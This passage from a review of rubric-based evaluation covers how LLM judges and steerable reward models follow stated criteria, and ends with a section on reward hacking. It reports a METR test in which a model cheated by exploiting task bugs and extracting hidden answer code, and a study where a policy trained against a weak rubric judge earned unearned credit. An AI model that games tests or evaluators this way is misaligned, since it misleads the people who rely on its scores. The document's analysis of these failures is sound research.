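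Generated lists also tend to be padded. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that most samples in an existing collection had at least seven criteria. When they deleted some at random and retrained a reward model, its accuracy changed by no more than 0.42 points. They instead have an LLM compare the preferred and rejected responses, quoting the passage behind each judgment, and then write a short list of criteria from the differences. They discard any list that leads a judge to pick the rejected response. An 8-billion-parameter judge given such criteria averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks without any training of its own, compared with 79.9% for an older Skywork reward model of the same size.

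This method gives up some of what makes a rubric useful. The model writes the criteria after seeing both responses, so the standard isn't fixed in advance and can change with every pair. The filter also keeps only criteria that reproduce the recorded preference. If the raters chose a confident but wrong answer, the filter will keep criteria that reward confidence and reject those that reward accuracy.

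Disagreement between human raters can limit how well criteria predict their preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43 for the whole group, and agreement was higher on law and science than on art and daily life. Scoring reports with criteria from the paper's trained generator identified the preferred one 65.68% of the time. A judge can exceed the rate at which two experts agree, so some of the remaining errors may be avoidable, although the paper calls 71.4% a practical upper bound.

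### Criteria that change during grading

People find it hard to write criteria before they have seen any responses. One practitioner whom Pan and colleagues interviewed struggled for this reason, and others needed several rounds of revision. They tended to start with objective qualities such as accuracy and think about style later.

Shankar and colleagues named the problem "criteria drift". They watched nine experienced developers use EvalGen to build checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each. Although the developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, they changed those criteria as they graded. Some added criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of error, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two developers at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided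 it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns.

Developers could also interpret the same short instruction differently. All of them had a criterion against extracting hashtags. One took this to mean that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the output shouldn't mention Nike at all. Another wanted Nike in the output but without the hash sign. EvalGen wrote both of them the same check for the "#" character, which matched the second developer's grades but not the first's. The first developer worked out what they wanted only after grading several outputs.

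Some of this drift improves the criteria. A developer who discovers a new kind of error should add it to the list. Relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" is more doubtful, because the developers may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model's output. Drift is most dangerous when developers are comparing models. If a developer settles the criteria while reading model A's responses, the rubric will cover A's errors in detail but may omit errors that only B makes. Drafting the rubric from a mixture of unlabelled responses from both models reduces this problem, and regrading everything with the final version ensures that both models are graded by the same standard.

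Shankar and colleagues go further and suggest that criteria may never fully settle, since new outputs keep raising new questions, but their study can't establish that. The developers had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and only three went back to revise their criteria after seeing the full results. The researchers had also recruited them through a social media post about the problem of validating evaluators, so they may have been more inclined than most to question their own standards. When the developers rated how well the final checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, their answers ranged from 1 to 6. A practical compromise is to use one dated version of the rubric throughout each comparison and revise it only between comparisons.

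### How the scoring rule can decide the result

A weighted sum lets strengths in one area make up for failures in another. This is often reasonable, but a food-safety website might prefer to reject any response that omits a warning, however brief and clear it is. Under that rule, response A fails whatever the weights are. Averaging over many responses can also hide failures. According to the medical survey, leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average.

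Rules that avoid weights also have drawbacks. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* used Pareto dominance, which ranks one text above another only if the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This leaves many pairs without a winner, and the paper found that combining the judges' scores this way reduced their agreement with people.

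The choice of rule can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On some tasks the model cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task prohibited. In one case it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the result under three rules:

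| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model, tasks and attempts are the same. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit on tasks it might have been able to solve honestly. Discarding those attempts avoids this problem but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes measures whether the model can reach the required result by any means, which might interest someone studying its ability to break into systems but not someone who wants to use it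 for programming.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so stating more clearly what was allowed might have changed the data as well as the score. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not alter its conclusions. METR published all three estimates, so readers can see how much of the result came from the rule.

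## Training evaluators to follow stated criteria, and testing whether they do

Written criteria help only if the evaluator applies them. Users can give an ordinary reward model a criterion only through the prompt, which works unreliably, and an LLM judge may interpret a criterion in its own way. Researchers have therefore trained evaluators that take the criteria as a separate input, so users can change them without retraining.

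The standard an evaluator applies can take several forms. LMUnit, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained to score unit tests, takes a question about the response. RewardAnything, from Yu and colleagues, takes a principle in plain language. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) uses examples of choices instead of a description. DeepSeek-GRM was trained to write its own principles for each prompt (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*).

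| Evaluator | Input besides the prompt and responses | Output | How a user changes the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit | One unit test | A score from 0 to 6 | By writing another test |
| DeepSeek-GRM | None | Principles, a critique and a score from 1 to 10 for each response | The model chooses the standard itself |
| RewardAnything | A principle | Reasoning, scores from 1 to 5 and a ranking | By writing another principle |
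| Hong and colleagues' model | Pairs of responses marked "chosen" and "rejected" | A quality score and a confidence score | By supplying other pairs |

### LMUnit

LMUnit is a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Given a unit test, a prompt and a response, it computes a probability for each whole-number score from 0 to 6 and returns the expected score:

expected score = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 6 × P(6)

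Suppose LMUnit gives one response a 10% chance of deserving a 3, a 50% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, for an expected score of 4.3. For another response, the chances are 20%, 60% and 20%, for an expected score of 4.0. A judge that reported only the most likely score would give both a 4. Reporting the expected score avoids some of the ties that make direct scoring a poor way to compare similar responses.

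Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- The text loss is the log loss on the words of a written explanation and on the score that follows. It teaches the model to imitate explained verdicts.
- The squared error is (y − ŷ)², where y is the score in the training data and ŷ is the expected score.
- The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between two responses' expected scores. For pairs marked as ties, it is the square of that difference, which pulls the two scores together.

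Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that each loss makes a small but consistent improvement. Their averages over six benchmarks don't quite support this:

| Losses used | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 74.6 | 81.2 |
| Text and squared error | 77.8 | 81.0 |
| All three | 77.4 | 81.7 |

Squared error clearly helped the small model. The other changes are less than a point, and two of the four steps lowered the average.

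The choice of training data had a larger effect. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 73.9 when trained only on ratings of five fixed attributes. Adding 10,000 examples from Prometheus, an earlier project on judges that follow rubrics, raised the average to 77.9. Adding another 13,000 synthetic examples with rubrics raised it to 81.5, almost the model's average with all the data. To make the synthetic examples, the researchers generated tests for each prompt, then responses that satisfied those tests to different degrees. Evidently, a model learns to apply criteria mainly from examples in which the score depends on a stated criterion.

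The finished model did about as well as GPT-4o on most of the benchmarks. The first two rows show correlations multiplied by 100, and the rest show accuracy as a percentage.

| Benchmark | Task | LMUnit (70 billion) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLASK | Match human scores on 12 skills | 72.0 | 69.0 |
| BiGGen Bench | Match human scores on 77 tasks | 67.7 | 65.0 |
| RewardBench | Pick the preferred response | 91.6 | 84.6 |
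| LFQA | Pick the long answer that experts preferred | 76.2 | 76.5 |
| InfoBench | Say whether a response follows an instruction | 89.0 | 92.8 |
| Contextual AI's own set | Say whether a response passes a unit test | 93.6 | 81.8 |

On the five public benchmarks, LMUnit averages 79.3 and GPT-4o averages 77.6. The paper reports 78.3 for GPT-4o, but that figure includes the company's own set, which the paper says is excluded from the average. In the last two rows, which are the closest to what a user of unit tests would do, LMUnit leads by 12 points on 190 finance and engineering questions that its makers chose, and trails by 4 points on the public set.

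LMUnit can also write an explanation before it scores, but this made it less accurate, lowering its average on three benchmarks from 77.1 to 70.0. Further training on pairs of good and bad explanations recovered only 1.1 points. This may be because a written argument commits the model to one score and so discards the finer information in the probabilities. Users must therefore choose between the most accurate scores and scores with reasons they can check. Even without explanations, they can see which tests a response failed, which is most of what helped developers find errors in the paper's human study.

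### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek-GRM, released in April 2025, came out of an experiment on whether principles help a judge. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write principles for each prompt and use them to score the responses. They kept the principles that led to the right verdict and compared them with principles that each judge wrote for itself.

| Judge and test set | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
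|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hard chat prompts | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, precise instructions | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, hard chat prompts | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, precise instructions | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

The judges' own principles made almost no difference in three of the four cases, while the filtered principles helped in all four. This shows that useful principles exist, but the researchers needed the correct verdicts to filter for them. The experiment doesn't show how to recognise useful principles when nobody knows the right answer.

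The researchers' solution was to train a model to write better principles. They started with Gemma 2 27B and trained it in two stages:

1. The model wrote principles, a critique and scores for responses whose correct ranking was known. The researchers discarded outputs that picked the wrong response, along with cases that the model got right every time, and trained it on the rest.
2. In reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 if it gave the best response the highest score and −1 if it didn't.

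A user can get a more accurate verdict by running the model several times, shuffling the responses each time, and adding up the scores. Eight runs turn a scale from 1 to 10 into one from 8 to 80, so ties become less common. Each run also uses different principles, so the result depends less on one poor choice. A second, scalar reward model can estimate which runs are correct, and the user then counts only the half it rates highest.

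Across several benchmarks, accuracy rose from 67.9% with one run to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. It reached 72.8% when the second model chose among the 32 runs. An ordinary LLM judge built from the same Gemma model gained only 0.6 points from eight runs, so the training seems to have made repeated runs more useful. Without the principles, single-run accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

These results show that criteria can improve accuracy, but they provide little evidence about whether users can steer the evaluator. The training rewards the model for reproducing recorded preferences, whatever principles it writes before judging. A model that picks its own criteria can't tailor them to a particular user who cares more about brevity.

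### RewardAnything and RABench

RewardAnything, from June 2025, lets the user choose the criteria. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as one favouring clear, concise language without jargon. They used 150 to train a version of Qwen3-8B and kept the other 50 for testing. The model takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, writes out its reasoning, and then scores and ranks all the responses.

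The training data consisted of about 4,000 lists of responses that other LLMs had ranked according to a principle. In reinforcement learning, 85% of the reward depended on how well the model's scores and ranking matched those of the other LLMs, and 15% on formatting. Large mistakes lowered the reward more than small ones. For example, if the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, putting the second response above the first would lower it more than swapping the second and third.

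RABench uses the 50 reserved principles to test whether evaluators can apply principles they haven't seen before. Ten language models wrote responses to prompts from RewardBench, each trying to follow a given principle. Four LLMs then scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm kept the parts of the ranking on which at least three of them agreed. Two people checked each ranking and agreed 89% of the time (kappa 0.57). The researchers kept only the rankings that both people accepted, which left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of responses.

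| Evaluator | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| FsfairX, a scalar reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar reward model | 63.0% |

The training improved Qwen3-8B by more than 10 points and brought it level with GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. The comparison is confounded, though, because GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were three of the four LLMs that ranked the responses, and RewardAnything learned from rankings made in much the same way.

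A model can also score fairly well on RABench without reading the principle. FsfairX scored 71.4% even though it wasn't trained to follow principles. This is probably because the ten models that wrote the responses were all trying to follow the same principle, and the stronger ones presumably wrote responses that were both better in general and closer to the principle. A version of RewardAnything that never saw any principles, in training or in use, still scored 67.4%. The principles therefore account for about 14 points of RewardAnything's score, and much of the rest may reflect ordinary judgments of quality.

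Unlike LMUnit, RewardAnything needs to reason in writing, and its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.9% when it didn't. The difference between the models may come from how they learned to reason. Reinforcement learning rewarded RewardAnything for reasoning that led to good rankings, while LMUnit learned mostly by imitating explanations. When Yu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with imitation, RewardAnything's accuracy on RABench fell to 62.3%, lower than that of Qwen3-8B without any of this training.

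On RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often the more attractive one, every evaluator had instructions to put accuracy above presentation and length. RewardAnything scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 77.4%. The wording of the principle also mattered, and versions with clear priorities and structured rules worked best. If a user cares about both accuracy and brevity, it therefore helps to say which comes first.

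### Steering with examples

Some users can recognise a good response more easily than they can describe one. Hong, Tang and Wang's reward model, ICRM, takes examples of the user's preferences instead of written criteria. The user supplies pairs of responses and marks the one they prefer in each pair. The model reads these pairs before it scores a new response, and its parameters stay the same.

For each response, ICRM produces a quality score and a confidence score. The difference between two responses' quality scores gives μ, the probability that the first beats the second, as in an ordinary reward model. The two confidence scores combine into a single number τ, which is larger when the model has more evidence. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value of the probability is. Its standard deviation is:

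√(μ × (1 − μ) / (τ + 1))

If μ is 0.8 and τ is 3, the standard deviation is 0.20, so the true probability could easily be well below 0.8. If τ is 10, the standard deviation is 0.12. An ordinary reward model would output 0.8 in both cases.

Hong and colleagues trained ICRM on a public collection of preferences, putting between one and 16 example pairs before each pair it had to judge. The loss rewards a high probability for the recorded choice but includes a penalty for moving away from a flat distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. The penalty has a weight of λ/N, where N is the number of examples, so it shrinks as the evidence grows. The loss is lowest when:

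μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

The researchers set λ = 0.1, which makes the best μ 0.92 after one example and 0.994 after 16. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss instead keeps falling as μ approaches 1, which encourages overconfidence.

ICRM can follow a standard that contradicts its training. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in two datasets so that the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response. With enough examples, the model picked the response that fitted the reversed labels up to 89% of the time. It also responded to a mix of reversed and unreversed examples in a test on moral dilemmas, where the researchers varied the share of reversed examples from 0 to 100%. With 64 examples, the rate at which the model followed the reversed preference differed from that share by 7.6 percentage points on average.

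For ordinary preferences, the method offers little advantage. On RM-Bench, ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one labeled pair as an example to 70.8% with 64. A standard reward model twice its size, trained on the same preferences, scored 70.2% without any examples.

Like other preference data, the examples record which response someone preferred but not why. A written criterion can give the reason, so combining a short description with a few examples might work better than either alone.

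### Changing the criterion while keeping the responses

An evaluator can score well on a benchmark without following the stated criterion if the criterion favors the responses it would have chosen anyway. A better test is to keep the responses the same, change the criterion and see which verdicts change. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) defines a judge's steerability as the share of items on which its verdict differs between two safety policies. One policy might class sexual content as unsafe while the other allows it.

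The share of changed verdicts doesn't show whether a judge follows a new policy, because a judge that answered at random would also change many verdicts. The tester also has to know which verdicts should change. If a new policy should reverse the verdict on 30 of 100 responses, a judge might reverse 24 of those 30 and 6 of the other 70. It would have changed 30 verdicts, as a perfect judge would, but 12 of its 100 verdicts would be wrong under the new policy. Reporting two rates is clearer: the judge made 80% of the necessary changes and reversed 9% of the verdicts that should have stayed the same. Running the judge twice under the same policy shows how many unnecessary changes come from noise.

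The opposite test keeps the criterion and changes the response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 493 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair were to the same conversation, but one should pass the rubric and the other should fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. The researchers had already found that the rubric's text alone was associated with the judge's verdicts. A judge can therefore react to the wording of a criterion without checking whether the response meets it. The model is small and dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show how newer judges would do, but it is a reason to run the test on them.

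### EVALUESTEER

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the first of these tests on a large scale, checking whether an evaluator changes its choice when given a user's values and preferred style.

The values came from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, family, politics and other subjects. The researchers used ten of its questions to place about 94,000 respondents on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security ("survival") to concern with quality of life ("self-expression"). The researchers picked 18 respondents with different combinations of values and turned each person's answers into about 200 plain statements.

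They then added four style preferences: long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. Pairing each of the 18 respondents with all 16 combinations of these preferences gave 288 user profiles.

For the responses, the researchers chose 24 questions that people had put to chatbots, such as whether family is important. GPT-4o wrote two replies to each question that leaned towards opposite values, then rewrote them in different styles. The long versions averaged 218 words and the short ones 49. For each profile, question and type of style, the researchers made six comparisons. In four, the replies expressed different values, and in the other two they differed only in style. This gives:

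288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 comparisons

EVALUESTEER is a stricter test of steering than RABench because it reuses the same replies for users with opposite preferences. An evaluator that ignores the user's profile should therefore be right about half the time.

The evaluators were four LLM judges (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two Skywork reward models. The best accuracy with a full profile was about 75%, and the same evaluator scored 42% without one. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%.

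The 99% is partly a result of selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when it saw just the relevant statements. GPT-4.1 was also not one of the six evaluators. The gap of about 25 points therefore doesn't show how much each evaluator would gain from a shorter profile. But the replies contained enough information for a strong model to choose correctly, so the evaluators probably struggled to find the few relevant statements among about 200. Writing out its reasoning helped GPT-4.1-mini by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values, but doing so didn't help Gemini, whose output the researchers had restricted, or Llama.

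Without a profile, the evaluators had clear preferences. They favoured secular replies, such as ones that gave God little importance, and leaned moderately towards self-expression. Most also preferred replies that were longer, colder and harder to read, although Gemini preferred short ones.

When a user's values favored one reply and their preferred style favored the other, and the profile didn't say which mattered more, the evaluators chose the reply that matched the style 33 percentage points more often. A full profile had about 200 statements on values and only four on style, so the researchers repeated the test with four of each and again found a strong preference for style. They interpret this as the evaluators putting style over substance. But they also note that the reply "misaligned" with the user's values was sometimes only more neutral than the other, while long replies had more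 than four times as many words as short ones. A user might reasonably accept a more neutral reply to avoid a much longer one.

The test also assumes that people want answers that reflect their own values. But a religious user who asks about the role of faith in schools may prefer a balanced account. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences depend on context and can conflict with their stated values. EVALUESTEER therefore provides better evidence of whether evaluators can use a profile than of what the profiled users would have chosen.

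Developers should give the evaluator a few criteria that apply to the task, because even if a long company handbook contains the right rule, the evaluator also has to find it.

### How quickly trained judges become outdated

A trained evaluator learns from the responses of models that exist at the time, and newer models write differently. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect of this using pairs of responses to maths problems and multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. On the maths problems, the weaker, mostly older models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%.

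The researchers trained each of three judges with three methods, once on responses from the weaker models and once on responses from the stronger ones. On maths, all nine versions trained on weaker models' responses were less accurate on stronger models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of this drop may be unrelated to age, because a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot.

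Retraining gives a cleaner comparison because both versions of the judge are tested on the same responses. Judges trained on stronger models' responses were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such responses than judges trained on weaker models' responses, with an average gain of about 4 points. They lost little accuracy on the older responses, with changes ranging from a 3.3-point loss to a 2.1-point gain, so developers can usually replace an old judge with a retrained one without keeping both. Continuing to train the old judge on new responses, instead of starting again, also gave much of the benefit.

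Judges had more trouble with new questions than with new models. In 17 of 18 cases, they did worse on maths questions that weren't in their training data than on questions that were, by up to 10.2 points, even though the responses to both were new. A judge that scores well on familiar questions may have learned something about those questions instead of how to judge.

Singh and colleagues tested whether judges could recognise correct answers, so their results may not apply exactly to criteria such as warmth or brevity. As models improve, it probably becomes harder to check whether a legal argument is sound, because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot, but it shouldn't become harder to check whether a response is under 60 words. LMUnit, DeepSeek-GRM and RewardAnything were all trained on responses written in 2025 or earlier, so anyone using them on current models should first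 check them against new human labels.

### Prompting a strong model instead

Given these results, a specially trained evaluator may not be worth having. GPT-4.1 matched RewardAnything on unseen principles without extra training, and GPT-4o was within two points of LMUnit on public benchmarks. Both general models are now old, and their successors probably follow criteria better. A developer who prompts a general model can also switch to a newer one without collecting data or training anything.

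One reply is that training makes small models good enough. RewardAnything, with only 8 billion parameters, gained more than 10 points on RABench from its training, which is fairly strong evidence for this. A small model also costs less to run, which matters when it has to score millions of responses. Its owner can keep it unchanged for years, whereas a company may withdraw a hosted model, making earlier scores hard to compare with new ones.

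Another reply is that general models have fixed preferences that instructions can't fully override. EVALUESTEER supports this for smaller, cheaper models, but it found similar weaknesses in the trained Skywork reward models and didn't test the strongest general models. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* suggests that a judge's safety training affects how far it follows a stated policy. If so, a specially trained evaluator might have an advantage when a user's standard conflicts with a general model's safety training, for instance in moderating adult fiction.

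Most developers would do well to start with a good general model and a short list of criteria, and test whether its verdicts change when the criteria do. Training a smaller evaluator makes sense if the general model fails this test or costs too much.

### Following a bad criterion

An evaluator that follows any criterion will also follow a harmful or self-serving one. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels, their model learned from examples alone to prefer harmful responses. But an evaluator that gives harmful responses high scores also has legitimate uses, such as helping a company find dangerous responses in its records. An evaluator built to refuse such criteria would be harder to misuse but less useful for this kind of work.

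Self-serving criteria are probably a more common problem. A developer whose model writes long, thorough answers can choose criteria that reward completeness. The scores would look normal because the evaluator would be applying those criteria correctly.

Defenders of written criteria can reply that people can at least inspect them, unlike the hidden standard of a scalar reward model. This argument is weaker for steering by examples, because a reader must infer the standard from dozens of pairs. The argument also assumes that someone independent reads the criteria, understands their effect and can object. The studies of these four evaluators don't test whether that happens.

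Publishing the criteria before collecting responses would make it harder to tailor the criteria to one model. But even if the developer published the scores for each criterion, critics would have to score the responses again to add a criterion the developer had left out.

*PReMISE* (2026) points out that a rubric can predict people's preferences on ordinary responses and still give high scores to responses designed to exploit its wording. An evaluator that applies the rubric literally would be more vulnerable to this than one that uses some judgment of its own. Testing the rubric on responses that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose would reveal these weaknesses before anyone relies on it.

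### Whose criteria apply

Someone still has to choose the criteria, and a developer who states none accepts the evaluator's defaults. In EVALUESTEER, those defaults were closest to the values of the secular, self-expressive group, which made up only 29% of the survey's respondents. The largest group, at 41%, held traditional values and put security first.

Letting each user set the criteria works for a personal assistant, where the user bears most of the consequences. But it requires information about the user, and Ghate and colleagues argue that such profiling should require users' consent and that users should be able to inspect and delete their profiles. Individual criteria don't work for decisions that need one answer, such as which model a hospital should buy. Patients, doctors and managers may want different things, and an evaluator can only show which model best meets each group's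 criteria.

Even an agreed list of criteria may not say what to do when they conflict. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a judge can then trade safety against brevity without leaving any record of the choice, and still agree closely with people. In one of the paper's tests, judges had to apply Pareto dominance instead of counting the criteria each response met. Under this rule, a response wins only if it does at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. In all 577 cases where a judge consistently picked a winner that the rule didn't support, it picked the response that met more criteria.

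People who share criteria may still disagree about whether a response meets them, as HealthBench's physicians did. The same paper examined 2,707 comparisons in MultiPref, a collection of human preferences with scores for separate criteria. When it replaced each rater's own scores with the average of other raters' scores, disagreement about which response was better rose from 0.6% to 28.8%. Whoever sets the standard therefore has to decide both which criteria to include and whose reading of each one counts.

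Training an evaluator on preferences alone leaves implicit which attributes should come first and how to resolve conflicts between them. Cao and colleagues recommend stating both in the training data, alongside the preferences. Their method gives each attribute one fixed weight, and they suggest this may be why retraining the whole judge worked better for three of the four judges they compared. A usable standard has to specify when its priorities change, because people may want brevity to count for more in a reply about train times than in one about a diagnosis.

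## Training a model against an evaluator, and reward hacking

When developers train a model by reinforcement learning, the model (called the policy) writes several responses to each prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. An evaluator that ranks finished models well can still work badly in training. Suppose a judge gives 21 undeserved points out of 100 to any response containing a certain vague sentence, and 1% of a finished model's responses contain it. The mistake raises that model's average by only 0.2 points, which hardly matters in a ranking. But training rewards the sentence every time it appears, and if the policy learns to add it to every response, the mistake raises the average by 21 points. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises the evaluator's score without raising the quality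 the score is meant to measure.

### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised policies against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Best-of-N sampling, which doesn't train the policy, produced a similar pattern.

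They related the gold score to the policy's KL divergence, a measure of how far its responses have moved from those it wrote before training. If d is the square root of this divergence, the formula for reinforcement learning is:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With α = 2 and β = 1, the gain peaks at a divergence of about 7.4 and disappears at about 55. Whatever the constants, the formula implies that the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks.

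Larger policies over-optimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. The usual precaution, a penalty on divergence, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and correcting for length didn't eliminate the over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the best stopping point must also depend on how many comparisons went into the reward model. A stopping point that worked in one project may therefore be wrong for another.

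### The rubric reward

Written criteria might seem harder to exploit than a reward model's hidden standard. In rubric-based training, an LLM judge decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / total of all weights, ignoring minus signs

Suppose a rubric has three desirable criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an undesirable one with a weight of −4. A response that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the undesirable one gets (5 + 2 + 4) / 14 = 11/14, or 0.79. If the judge wrongly decides that a vague sentence meets the second criterion, the reward rises to 14/14.

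A common training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each response with others to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses, and only one contains the vague sentence, which mistakenly earns it three points. If the others all get 11/14, that response has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others has about −0.26. Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation of the scores, these advantages would be the same if the mistaken credit were worth only one point. A response that had really met the criterion would also get the same advantage.

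*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes this kind of exploitation as overfitting. A careful author could write many different rubrics for the same prompt, and the policy learns the peculiarities of the one it trains on.

### What happened with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, studied the problem in detail in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

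A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to responses to 300 test prompts. Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge and field | Agreement with panel before training | Match with human experts (macro-F1) | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
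|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 76.3 | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 74.5 | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 80.2 | Stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 80.1 | Stayed at 19–28% |

The two judges behaved very differently in training, even though their accuracy on ordinary responses from older GPT-4 models was similar. They were only about 4 to 6 points apart in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. With a gap that small, someone choosing between them for a leaderboard might reasonably have taken the cheaper one.

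The rising percentages don't prove hacking by themselves, because a judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria at every check, and these mistakes make up a growing share of new credits as real improvements run out. Some of the panel's rejections in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may also be mistakes, since GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts about as well as the panel members did (79.4 to 81.3). The panel's scores are clearer evidence of hacking. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score kept rising.

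HealthBench, the medical test with physicians' criteria, gives a check with different rubrics. GPT-4.1 graded the responses to 1,000 of its prompts.

| Training step | Score with GPT-4o-mini as training judge | Score with GPT-OSS-120B as training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 400 | 0.280 | 0.313 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

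With the weak judge, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200 (the paper reports 25%, but its figures give 19%). It still finished well above where it started, though stopping earlier would have given a better result. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The same pattern appeared in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the share of rejected credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

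### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues had an LLM describe each of 53,447 mistaken credits and sorted the descriptions into three types. One of the rubrics' criteria asks a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). It can illustrate all three:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion with several requirements. It might credit a response that mentions the plasma but not the hemodilution.
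- In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied as if the response had stated it. It might credit "blood becomes more dilute" and fill in the reason itself.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely. It might credit any passage about blood changes in pregnancy.

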